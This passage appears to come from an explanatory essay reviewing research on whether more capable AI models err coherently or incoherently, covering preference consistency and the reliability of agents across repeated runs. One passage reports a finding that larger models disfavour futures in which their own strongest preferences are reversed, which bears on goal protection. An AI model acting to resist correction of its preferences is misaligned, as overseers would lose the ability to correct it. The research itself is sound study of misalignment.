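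During training, a model was always given a position that the program had actually reached. In the test, it followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps. An early mistake could therefore lead it to a position that had rarely or never appeared in training, where its next prediction might be worse.

Larger models predicted the steps more accurately, stayed close to the correct path for longer, and ended nearer the bottom of the bowl. As size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably.

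However, variance means something different here than in the tests of language models. The software always picked the most likely token, so the variance comes from differences between starting points, not between reruns.

A fixed habit can therefore count as variance. For example, a model might descend a one-dimensional bowl whose lowest point is at 0 and always stop 0.1 short. It ends at −0.1 when it starts from the left and at 0.1 when it starts from the right. Its average endpoint is 0, so it has no bias and its error-incoherence is 1, although it makes the same kind of mistake every time. A model that always ends at 0.1 has an error-incoherence of 0. Both models give the same result each time they are rerun from the same starting point.

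In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM raises another objection to the experiment. He argues that the small models' bias comes from a lack of ability and doesn't indicate a wrong goal. The details of the experiment support him, because the smallest models get stuck rather than pursue a different goal. Hägele and colleagues report that these models reach a point where they can no longer follow the correct path and then stagnate, which reduces their variance.

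A commenter on the critique replied that the faster fall in bias is still evidence that models learn the right target first, though how strong this evidence is remains an open question. Many people who worry about misaligned AI instead expect a model to become good at achieving things in general while its training leaves open what it should achieve. Such a model would tend to fail by competently pursuing the wrong target, so bias would dominate its errors.

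The evidence seems to me a weak guide to that worry, but only because of how the task was built. Every training path led to the same correct destination, so the models had no plausible wrong goal to learn. Researchers could test the worry more directly by training models on paths that fit two destinations equally well, then moving the destinations apart to see which one larger models approach and how reliably.

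### The argument over what to emphasize

According to the abstract of the 2026 paper, the effect of size depends on the experiment, but "in several settings, larger, more capable models are more incoherent". RobertM calls this technically true but selective. He says error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with size in most of the experiments. He counts the optimizer-imitation experiment and the two Gemma 3 tests as the clear exceptions, and thinks the increases for Qwen3 look like noise. Even for Gemma 3, he notes, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest.

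RobertM originally wrote that coherence increased with size in "almost every experiment". He softened this after a commenter pointed out that comparisons between frontier models had no clear direction. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 had lower error-incoherence than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and higher on others.

The same commenter objected to treating the hardest group as an exception when it is the end of a steady progression. Larger models make clearly more consistent errors on easy questions, but this effect shrinks as questions get harder, until size makes little difference or makes errors slightly less consistent. This is a fair criticism of counting how many groups show each trend, because the hardest questions are the most relevant to future systems that will do harder work. But the arithmetic of pass rates can produce the same progression, so it needn't mean that large models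 are especially prone to becoming erratic on hard problems.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. By his count, error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings, the survey and the imitation of an optimizer, and results were mixed in the third, language models.

His conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't consistently reduce error incoherence on fixed tasks is sounder than this count. The survey recorded opinions about coherence in general, and the optimizer experiment measured differences between starting points. Only the language-model experiments measured how a model's errors vary across repeated attempts at the same task, and those are the ones with mixed results.

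One heading in the paper says that larger and more intelligent systems are "sometimes" more incoherent, but the text below it says "often". The data support "sometimes". The revised online summary by Hägele and colleagues is closer to the evidence. It describes the relationship as inconsistent and says that making models larger doesn't reliably reduce error-incoherence. An earlier version of this claim was about hard problems, and RobertM goes too far when he says that the evidence actively contradicts it, because size mostly failed to reduce error-incoherence on the hardest questions.

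The two sides also disagree about whether we can learn anything about much more capable systems from such trends. Sohl-Dickstein expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do, because scaling laws for a model's total loss have often held from small models up to large ones. RobertM rejects extrapolating from tiny models to superintelligence.

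The trend for the hardest questions may not continue in larger models, because those questions will become easy as models improve, and error-incoherence on easy questions has fallen with size. Error-incoherence on the hardest questions could therefore rise for a while and then fall, once the occasional mistakes are gone and the only errors left are on questions that a model always gets wrong.

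## Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

If more capable systems come closer to maximizing utility, they should have fewer preference cycles. Researchers can't test this by measuring error-incoherence, because there is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer a kayak to a horse. Instead, they look at the model's choices between pairs of options. Cycles are rarer in more capable models, but stricter tests have found inconsistencies that counting cycles misses.

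### How choices become utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and required it to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options. The 500 descriptions form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some, concentrating on options that seemed close in value or had appeared in few earlier questions.

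They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the value a chooser puts on an option varies around an average each time. If option x has an average utility of μ(x) and a variance of σ²(x), the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a bicycle has an average utility of 2 and an umbrella has 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(2), so the chooser should pick the bicycle about 98 percent of the time. If the averages were only half a point apart, the figure would be 69 percent.

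The researchers fit averages and variances to a language model's choices, then check whether these numbers predict choices left out of the fitting. If the model's preferences were mostly cyclical, no set of averages would predict them well.

### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models from 2023 and 2024, measuring capability by MMLU score. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of more capable models more accurately. These models were also more decisive, meaning that they favored one option more strongly and did so whichever option came first. Preference cycles became rarer, and in the largest models they appeared in fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen sets of three options. A model that answered at random would have cycles in 25 percent of sets, because the three pairwise choices can turn out in eight ways, two of which are cycles.

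Decisiveness alone wouldn't be evidence of coherence. The diner with cyclic tastes in pizza could be completely decisive about all three toppings.

The fall in cycles is better evidence, but part of it may come from a fall in noise. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the wrong option in a fraction e of its choices. Its three choices form a cycle if it errs only between A and C, with probability e(1 − e)², or only on the other two pairs, with probability e²(1 − e), for a total of e(1 − e). A model that errs 10 percent of the time will have cycles in 9 percent of sets of three options, and one that errs 1 percent of the time will have them in about 1 percent, even though both have the same ranking.

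However, reducing noise removes cycles only if there is an underlying ranking. A model that picked its answers at random once and then always repeated them would have no noise, but it would still have cycles in 25 percent of sets. So the largest models' choices follow one ranking closely. The smaller models may have lacked a ranking, or they may have had one and made more errors in reporting it. Researchers could find out by asking a small model each question many times and counting cycles among its majority choices.

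### Models that favor one position

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 newer models and had them carry out their choices. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions, usually from Quora, and answered it. In another, it picked one of two tasks from GDPval, a set of realistic job assignments, and began working on it. The researchers measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks.

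On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfectly straight decline, and 0 would be no trend.) Replacing the capability index with any of six other measures, including release date, gave similar correlations, from −0.64 to −0.82.

Position bias complicates this result. When choosing between two work tasks with no preference for either, Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first one about 99.6 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues presented the options in random order, so a model like this would choose almost at random and have many preference cycles, regardless of its preferences between the tasks.

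The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the most biased models, those that would pick the option in their favored position at least 76 percent of the time when choosing between equally attractive options. For the 14 models left in the Quora experiment, the correlation weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was −0.43 and could easily be due to chance with so few models. On the work tasks, the correlation across the remaining 13 models was −0.25. Before the exclusions, correlations for these tasks using the six other capability measures had ranged from −0.41 to −0.63. The trend therefore holds up fairly well in the Quora experiment and mostly disappears on the work tasks, though 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate trend there.

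Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a user can rely on a model, since anyone who controls the order of the options can steer a model that is biased by their order. But habitually choosing the first option is different from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If capable models make fewer cyclic choices mainly because they have lost that habit, they may be no closer to having a goal.

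Reasoning is another possible cause of the trend. None of the six lowest-scoring models reasoned before answering, while the six highest-scoring models all could. On the Quora questions, models that reasoned had an average position bias of 94 points on the scale used for chess ratings, compared with 230 for the others. Some of the apparent effect of capability may come from giving a model time to consider both options.

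### Indifference or a gap

Mazeika and colleagues interpret position bias as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, regardless of which was listed as A. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. Averaging over the two orders turns the $3,000 answers into a 50–50 preference, and doing so greatly improved the fit of the utility model for many language models.

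In this example, GPT-4o could have been indifferent between the money and the car, or it could have had a preferential gap between them. Thornley's test distinguishes the two by slightly improving one option. An indifferent model would prefer $3,001 to the car in both orders, while a model that still answered "A" both times when offered $3,500 would have a gap. The example can't show which was true of GPT-4o because the increase from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large.

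Mazeika and colleagues treat the trend in decisiveness as a sign that larger models' preferences are becoming complete, but the models could be narrowing gaps in their preferences, breaking ties or making fewer mistakes.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

A count of cycles records which option wins but not how often. Strong stochastic transitivity also constrains the percentages. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it has to pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages:

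P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)].

For example, a model might pick tea over coffee 80 percent of the time and coffee over juice 70 percent of the time. It should then pick tea over juice at least 80 percent of the time, because tea is further above juice than it is above coffee. If it picked tea over juice only 60 percent of the time, it would violate the condition without creating a cycle, since it would still usually pick tea. At 40 percent, it would also create a cycle.

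### Better versions of the same option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argued that it is easy to fit utilities to a fixed set of choices, and that coherent values should also extend to new cases. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven versions of each, varying a single property. One set might range from a barely working generator to an excellent one. They discarded any set whose order GPT-5.5 didn't reliably recognize, which left 100 sets.

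The researchers compared every version of the generator with the same 30 unrelated statements. A model should choose a better version over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. If the generator's win rate falls at any of the six steps, the whole ladder fails for that statement.

Only 59.5 percent of these comparisons passed on average, and the best result was 80.1 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. When asked to choose between two versions from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so the low pass rate wasn't due to confusion about which version was better.

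These failures don't contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. If a model picks the fourth generator over a kayak 90 percent of the time but the better fifth one only 80 percent of the time, it violates strong stochastic transitivity. But it still prefers both generators to the kayak, so there is no cycle. The test is also strict, because one dip is enough to fail. A model that got each step right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 0.95⁶ = 74 percent of its comparisons.

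Coherence on this test didn't rise steadily with size in the GPT-5.4 family, OpenAI models that come in three sizes:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The mid-sized model did best in both columns, and the smallest model with reasoning beat the largest without it. Two much smaller models with no reasoning mode, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, scored about the same as the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale.

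That conclusion depends heavily on one model family. Reasoning added only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron 3 Super, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score by 8.8. The effect of size is also hard to isolate, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this might make the small models more coherent, but they didn't test it.

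Another problem is that a model can pass by ignoring the ladder. If it never chooses the generator, its win rate is 0 at all seven levels, which counts as perfect because the rate never falls. Never choosing it may be sensible when the alternative is saving a child's life. But Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest score, also had the smallest share of comparisons with a statistically reliable trend, 58 percent. Reasoning reduced that share for all three GPT-5.4 models too, so some of their improvement may come from flatter responses. Flatness doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full model, because Mini had a larger share of reliable trends as well as fewer dips.

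### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether a single ranking plus random noise could explain the violations. They had seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) compare items within four sets of 50, judging which joke was funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which radioactive isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders.

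They measured how far the models' percentages fell short of strong stochastic transitivity and compared this with simulated choices from one noisy ranking. In nearly every case, the models' shortfall was too large to be sampling noise. It remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so position bias can't be the whole explanation. Some preferences were circular. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

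A model that switches between several consistent rankings could produce such a cycle. Suppose it uses one of these rankings each time, with equal probability:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B.

Each ranking is transitive, but overall the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and found that the mixtures usually predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

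The seven models have between 7 and 35 billion parameters, and the study wasn't designed to measure a trend with size. Two families include an older, smaller model and a newer, larger one, which allows a rough comparison of the effective number of rankings in each (1 means that a single ranking carries all the weight):

| | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
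| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The larger Qwen model had fewer rankings in three of the four tasks, although one of the two Qwen figures for car dilemmas and one of the two for half-lives came from unreliable fits. The larger Gemma model had a single ranking for car dilemmas but about three for jokes. A single ranking can also reflect ignorance, because models that know very little about half-lives may fall back on one uninformative ranking.

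The test also rules out less than it first appears to. The simulated choices assume that every item has the same amount of noise, while *Utility Engineering* lets the variance differ from one option to another. Add a mystery box to the bicycle and umbrella, with an average utility of 3 and a variance of 8.5, because the chooser imagines something different in it each time. The formula then gives these probabilities:

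- mystery box over bicycle: Φ(1 ÷ 3) = 63 percent
- bicycle over umbrella: Φ(2 ÷ 1) = 98 percent
- mystery box over umbrella: Φ(3 ÷ 3) = 84 percent.

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 98 percent, so a single ranking with uneven noise violates it. But such a ranking can't produce a true majority cycle like the one involving the athlete, because the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time. The average shortfall includes both kinds of violation, so it doesn't measure how common those cycles are.

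### Averaging can create a ranking

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found little support for mixtures of rankings on a different task. They asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of choices covered seven moral principles, and they read the probabilities from the first token of the answer instead of estimating them from repeated samples.

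In 60 percent of the sets, one ranking matched the model's majority choices. Random choices among seven options would fit a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time, so the models' choices were far more structured than random ones. But the models rarely followed the ranking firmly. Only 13 percent of the sets fit when the higher-ranked violation had to have a probability of at least 90 percent, and only 22 percent fit a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the choices that broke it, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

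When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models fit a single ranking. For three of those four, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets. A simple case shows how this can happen:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

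The model's preferences form a cycle when the options are in the original order and the opposite cycle when they are reversed. The averages still rank A above B and B above C, even though the model's preferences did not follow that ranking in either order.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, which could account for some of the coherence they found. Averaging is less likely to explain why coherence rose with capability. Order affected their larger models less, so averaging hid less inconsistency in them than in the smaller ones.

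### Adding a third option

Financial choices give clearer evidence because they involve fewer considerations. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. The models' choices were transitive in all or nearly all cases.

They did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option doesn't change the relative appeal of the existing ones. (This differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns gambles.) If a model picks one fund over another in a ratio of three to two, adding a third fund with a lower return and a higher risk than either shouldn't change that ratio. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an inferior option like this can change the strength of the preference, as can moving an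 option within the list. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so the instability would change a decision only when the model was close to indifferent, though a seller could still exploit those cases by adding a decoy.

Transitive preferences are easy to maintain when each option is described by only two numbers. Subtracting half of each fund's risk from its return, for example, would rank every fund without cycles. Near-perfect scores on this task also leave almost no room for more capable models to improve.

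### A ranking without a goal

The decline in preference cycles has appeared in two generations of models and with two kinds of options, although position bias and reasoning probably account for some of it. Even a complete absence of cycles would not show that a model wants anything.

A model that knows its geography will rank cities consistently by population, but that wouldn't show that it wants cities to be large. Some of DeepSeek-R1 14B's inferred rankings put Denver third, while the main one put it 41st, which looks like confusion about a fact. Similarly, a model asked about kayaks and global poverty might be reporting which outcomes people generally consider better. It would then become more consistent as it learned more about people's opinions, without acquiring a goal of its own.

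Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities also become more similar to one another as the models get larger, and they suggest overlapping training data as the reason. This similarity is consistent with the models reporting common opinions, but also with their having absorbed the same values from the same text.

Some of their other experiments tested for more than a consistent ranking. One tested whether models value a gamble at its expected utility, and larger models came closer to doing so. Larger models also valued some situations in proportion to how likely those situations were to lead to good results, as someone might value working hard because it often leads to a promotion. These are signs of a more unified system of judgments, but a well-informed observer who wanted none of the outcomes could make the same judgments.

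The researchers also posed open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, and smaller ones did so less often. The ranking therefore carries over to questions that don't offer two choices, although the model still only has to name a painting. Wang and colleagues come closer to testing action because their models had to do the task they picked, but a model that chooses a task won't necessarily work harder at it.

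One result bears on Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare various events with futures in which the model's own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. They add that this doesn't show that current models resist attempts to change them. A model that considers an outcome bad could also rate a future in which it favors that outcome as bad, without doing anything to prevent that future.

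### Larger models discount the future more like people

*Utility Engineering* found that more capable models were less coherent in at least one respect. It asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. As capability rose, the choices fit a hyperbolic discounting curve better and an exponential one worse. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

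Exponential discounting reduces a reward's value by the same percentage for each month of delay, while hyperbolic discounting reduces it by a larger percentage for the first months than for later ones. For example, a hyperbolic chooser might divide a sum by 1 plus the number of months until it arrives. This chooser values $1,000 now at 1,000 and $1,500 next month at 750, so it takes the $1,000. If both payments are a year further away, it values them at about 77 and 107, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. When the year is over, it changes its mind and takes the $1,000.

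A trader could profit from such a reversal by selling the chooser the later payment and then buying it back at a discount. Mazeika and colleagues take the hyperbolic curve as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the long term, but they didn't test whether any model would reverse its choice. If the curve holds when both payments are in the future, the larger models would have fewer cycles among outcomes but would be less consistent about time.

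## Consistency of AI agents over long tasks and repeated runs

AI companies want agents that can finish longer jobs, and some critics of the hot mess hypothesis think this is enough to refute it. One critic asked how agents could be getting less coherent while the whole industry competes to make them work for longer without losing track of the task. To solve a new problem, an agent has to build on a series of smaller solutions, and it fails if it forgets what they were for. The critic granted that some abilities could improve without the skill of keeping track, but argued that companies are paying for the ones that need it.

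Sohl-Dickstein replies that companies push to reduce total error but not to change how it splits into bias and variance. That split is a different property from goal persistence. Suppose the shopkeeper's agent used to abandon half of its week-long projects and now abandons one in ten. Its goal persistence has improved, as the critic expected. But we can't tell from the lower failure rate whether it abandons the same project every time or a different one each week.

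Some companies may prefer an agent that fails randomly, and others one that repeats the same mistake. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that people review a coding assistant's work before using it, while a customer-service chatbot's answer is often final. A programmer with good tests would rather have random failures, because a second attempt may succeed. An airline whose chatbot issues refunds might prefer a repeated mistake, because it can write a rule against it.

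### What time horizons show about persistence

The most widely cited evidence about longer tasks is *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a tracker kept by the AI evaluation organization METR. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent.

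In January, METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks and put GPT-5 at 3 hours 34 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, has a horizon of at least 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

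This growth partly reflects greater goal persistence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the metric, attributes the longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The tasks also require persistence. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them among themselves. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

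A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 16 hours, not to how long an agent can stay on task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier ones. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts therefore exaggerate progress. He reports that from June to October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

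The choice of tasks affects the results even within METR's own tests. The larger task set raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent but the one for Claude Opus 4.5 by only 11 percent.

### Whether the remaining failures repeat

A time horizon doesn't show whether an agent passes half the tasks every time or every task half the time.

METR reports that GPT-5 was somewhere in between. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it passed the mixed tasks half the time. Half of all its runs would then fail, and two-thirds of those failures would be on tasks it never passed. The chance that rerunning a failure would produce a success is

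(⅓ × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ ½ = ⅙.

This is the same ratio as error-incoherence for pass/fail tests. If every task had been a coin flip, the ratio would have been ½. So most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks were repeatable, meaning that trying again would probably not have helped.

Six runs give only a rough picture of each task. An agent that passes a task 90 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of passing all six runs (0.9⁶ = 0.53), so GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks it "always" passed if it ran them more times. The split into thirds also covers only one model, so it can't show whether the share of repeatable failures is rising. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench, but they compared tasks, not weaker and stronger agents.

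### The half-life calculation

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail more often on longer tasks in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance. If H is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

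P(success) = (½)^(t/H).

To find the 80 percent horizon, set the left side to 0.8 and solve for t:

t/H = log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 = 0.32.

An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours should therefore have an 80 percent horizon of about 5 hours 9 minutes. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at only 3 hours 6 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon was at least 16 hours, so the ratio of its 80 percent horizon to its 50 percent horizon is at most about 0.19.

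The model's success rate thus drops below 80 percent sooner than a constant failure rate would predict, but takes longer to fall from there to 50 percent. Differences between tasks of the same length could cause this. For example, an agent might be familiar with half the tasks at every length, and have a half-life of one week (168 hours) on those and four hours on the rest. On 16-hour tasks, it would succeed at 94 percent of the familiar ones and 6 percent of the unfamiliar ones, which averages 50 percent. Its overall success rate would fall to 80 percent at about 2 hours 50 minutes, so the ratio of the 80 percent length to the 50 percent length would be 0.18.

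This agent's failures would mostly be repeatable. About 94 percent of its failures on 16-hour tasks would be on unfamiliar ones, and rerunning a failed task would succeed only 12 percent of the time. If the gap between the two horizons does come from differences between tasks, it is evidence against the idea that a capable agent fails at random.

The gap has other possible causes. An agent might make most of its fatal mistakes at the start, for example by misreading the instructions, so its risk of failure per minute falls as it works. This would produce a low ratio even if the mistakes differed from run to run.

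The time a task takes people may also be a poor measure of how much an agent has to get right. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30. Under the half-life model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would pass 98 percent of the 2-minute tasks but only 71 percent of the 30-minute ones. The chance of failure per minute of human work is therefore not constant, at least for short tasks.

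The figures for Mythos Preview are also uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It estimates both horizons from a single fitted curve, so a few unexpected failures on short tasks can lower the 80 percent horizon. The ratio is a reason to look at repeated runs of individual tasks, which give more direct evidence.

### Stronger agents repeat their successes more

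In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work such as using a browser or editing documents. The first two columns below are their results, and the other two are calculated from them. The last column is a range because the published rates don't distinguish tasks an agent solved once from those it solved twice.

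| Agent's model | Success on one run | Success on all three runs | Share of successes on tasks solved all three times | Chance that rerunning a failure succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 87% | 15–30% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 79% | 14–29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 70% | 15–31% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32.9% | 22.2% | 67% | 8–16% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 25.3% | 15.2% | 60% | 7–14% |
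| OpenCUA | 22.6% | 12.5% | 55% | 7–13% |

The stronger the agent, the more often its successes came from tasks it could solve every time. But rerunning a failure was more likely to help the three strongest agents than the two weakest, which usually failed because the task was beyond them. Measured by error-incoherence, the top three were therefore less consistent than the bottom two, even though a user would find them more dependable. The top three show no clear trend in how often a rerun would help. The agents also ran in different software, so the table can't isolate the effect of the model.

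Even a strong agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on another. Over ten runs, GPT-5 solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent every time.

Some of this inconsistency came from unclear instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote them to make the scoring criteria explicit, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. Kimi's share rose only from 35.7 to 38.2 percent. An agent that interprets a vague request differently each time may be making a reasonable guess in every run, much as Graham and colleagues argued about ambiguous questions.

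Random sampling does not fully explain the agents' inconsistency. When the three weakest agents always picked the most likely token and other sources of randomness in the computation were removed, UI-TARS and OpenCUA became more reliable, but Qwen's rate of success on all three runs fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent. None of the three became fully reliable. Cosmetic changes to the screen reduced Claude's rate from 61.2 to 55.7 percent.

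### Why a consistency score can favor weak agents

Rabanser and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about stronger agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

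Accuracy rose much more than reliability over those 24 months. The researchers' overall reliability score combines consistency between runs, resistance to small changes in the task and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their approach varies more between runs. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in every run but in different orders.

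Their measure of whether results repeat also gives weak agents an advantage. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's score is

(2p − 1)².

A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. A small model that solves each task in 10 percent of runs therefore scores 0.64, while a larger one that solves each task in 70 percent of runs scores 0.16. The small model scores higher, despite succeeding less often, because it fails more consistently than the larger one succeeds. This may explain some of smaller models' advantage, though it wouldn't explain differences in the order of their actions.

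Consistency has barely improved on GAIA, and that result is harder to dismiss. As models pass more tasks, their results should eventually become more consistent, because a task that a model passes every time gets a full consistency score. If accuracy rises and consistency doesn't, the model must be solving many of the newly solved tasks only some of the time.

### The newest agents

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in fields such as medicine and finance. It ran each agent five times on 50 tasks and counted how many tasks moved between the benchmark's three bands (pass, partial credit and fail).

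| Agent's model | Tasks whose results changed band |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% |

These results don't show that newer models are more consistent across runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.6, but Opus 5.5 was less consistent than Opus 5. The measurement is also noisy. In a separate set of runs with Sonnet 4.6, 25.3 percent of 87 tasks changed band. The table uses 50 of those 87 tasks. A random sample of that size should have contained about 13 unstable tasks, but the runs on those 50 tasks produced 23. Differences of 10 or 15 percentage points between models may therefore mean little.

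On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the newer versions of Opus and GPT Sol had more stable passes than the older ones. About 28 percent of Opus 5.5's recorded passes were unstable, meaning they were not repeated consistently across five runs, compared with 35 percent for Opus 5. The figure was 30 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sediqin and colleagues treat this improvement as only a trend because the uncertainty ranges overlap. Claude Fable 5.1 had more recorded passes than either Sol model, but 49 percent of them were unstable.

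Failures on Agents' Last Exam mostly remained failures when the tasks were rerun, or at least the reruns gave consistent results. The five agents in the original study had a total of 74 failures on the repeated tasks, and in 53 of these cases (72 percent), all five reruns landed in the same band. For Sonnet 4.6 in the larger set of runs, differences between tasks explained 78 percent of the variation in scores, and differences between runs of the same task explained the rest. Most of the variation between runs came from a minority of tasks, similar to the pattern METR found for GPT-5.

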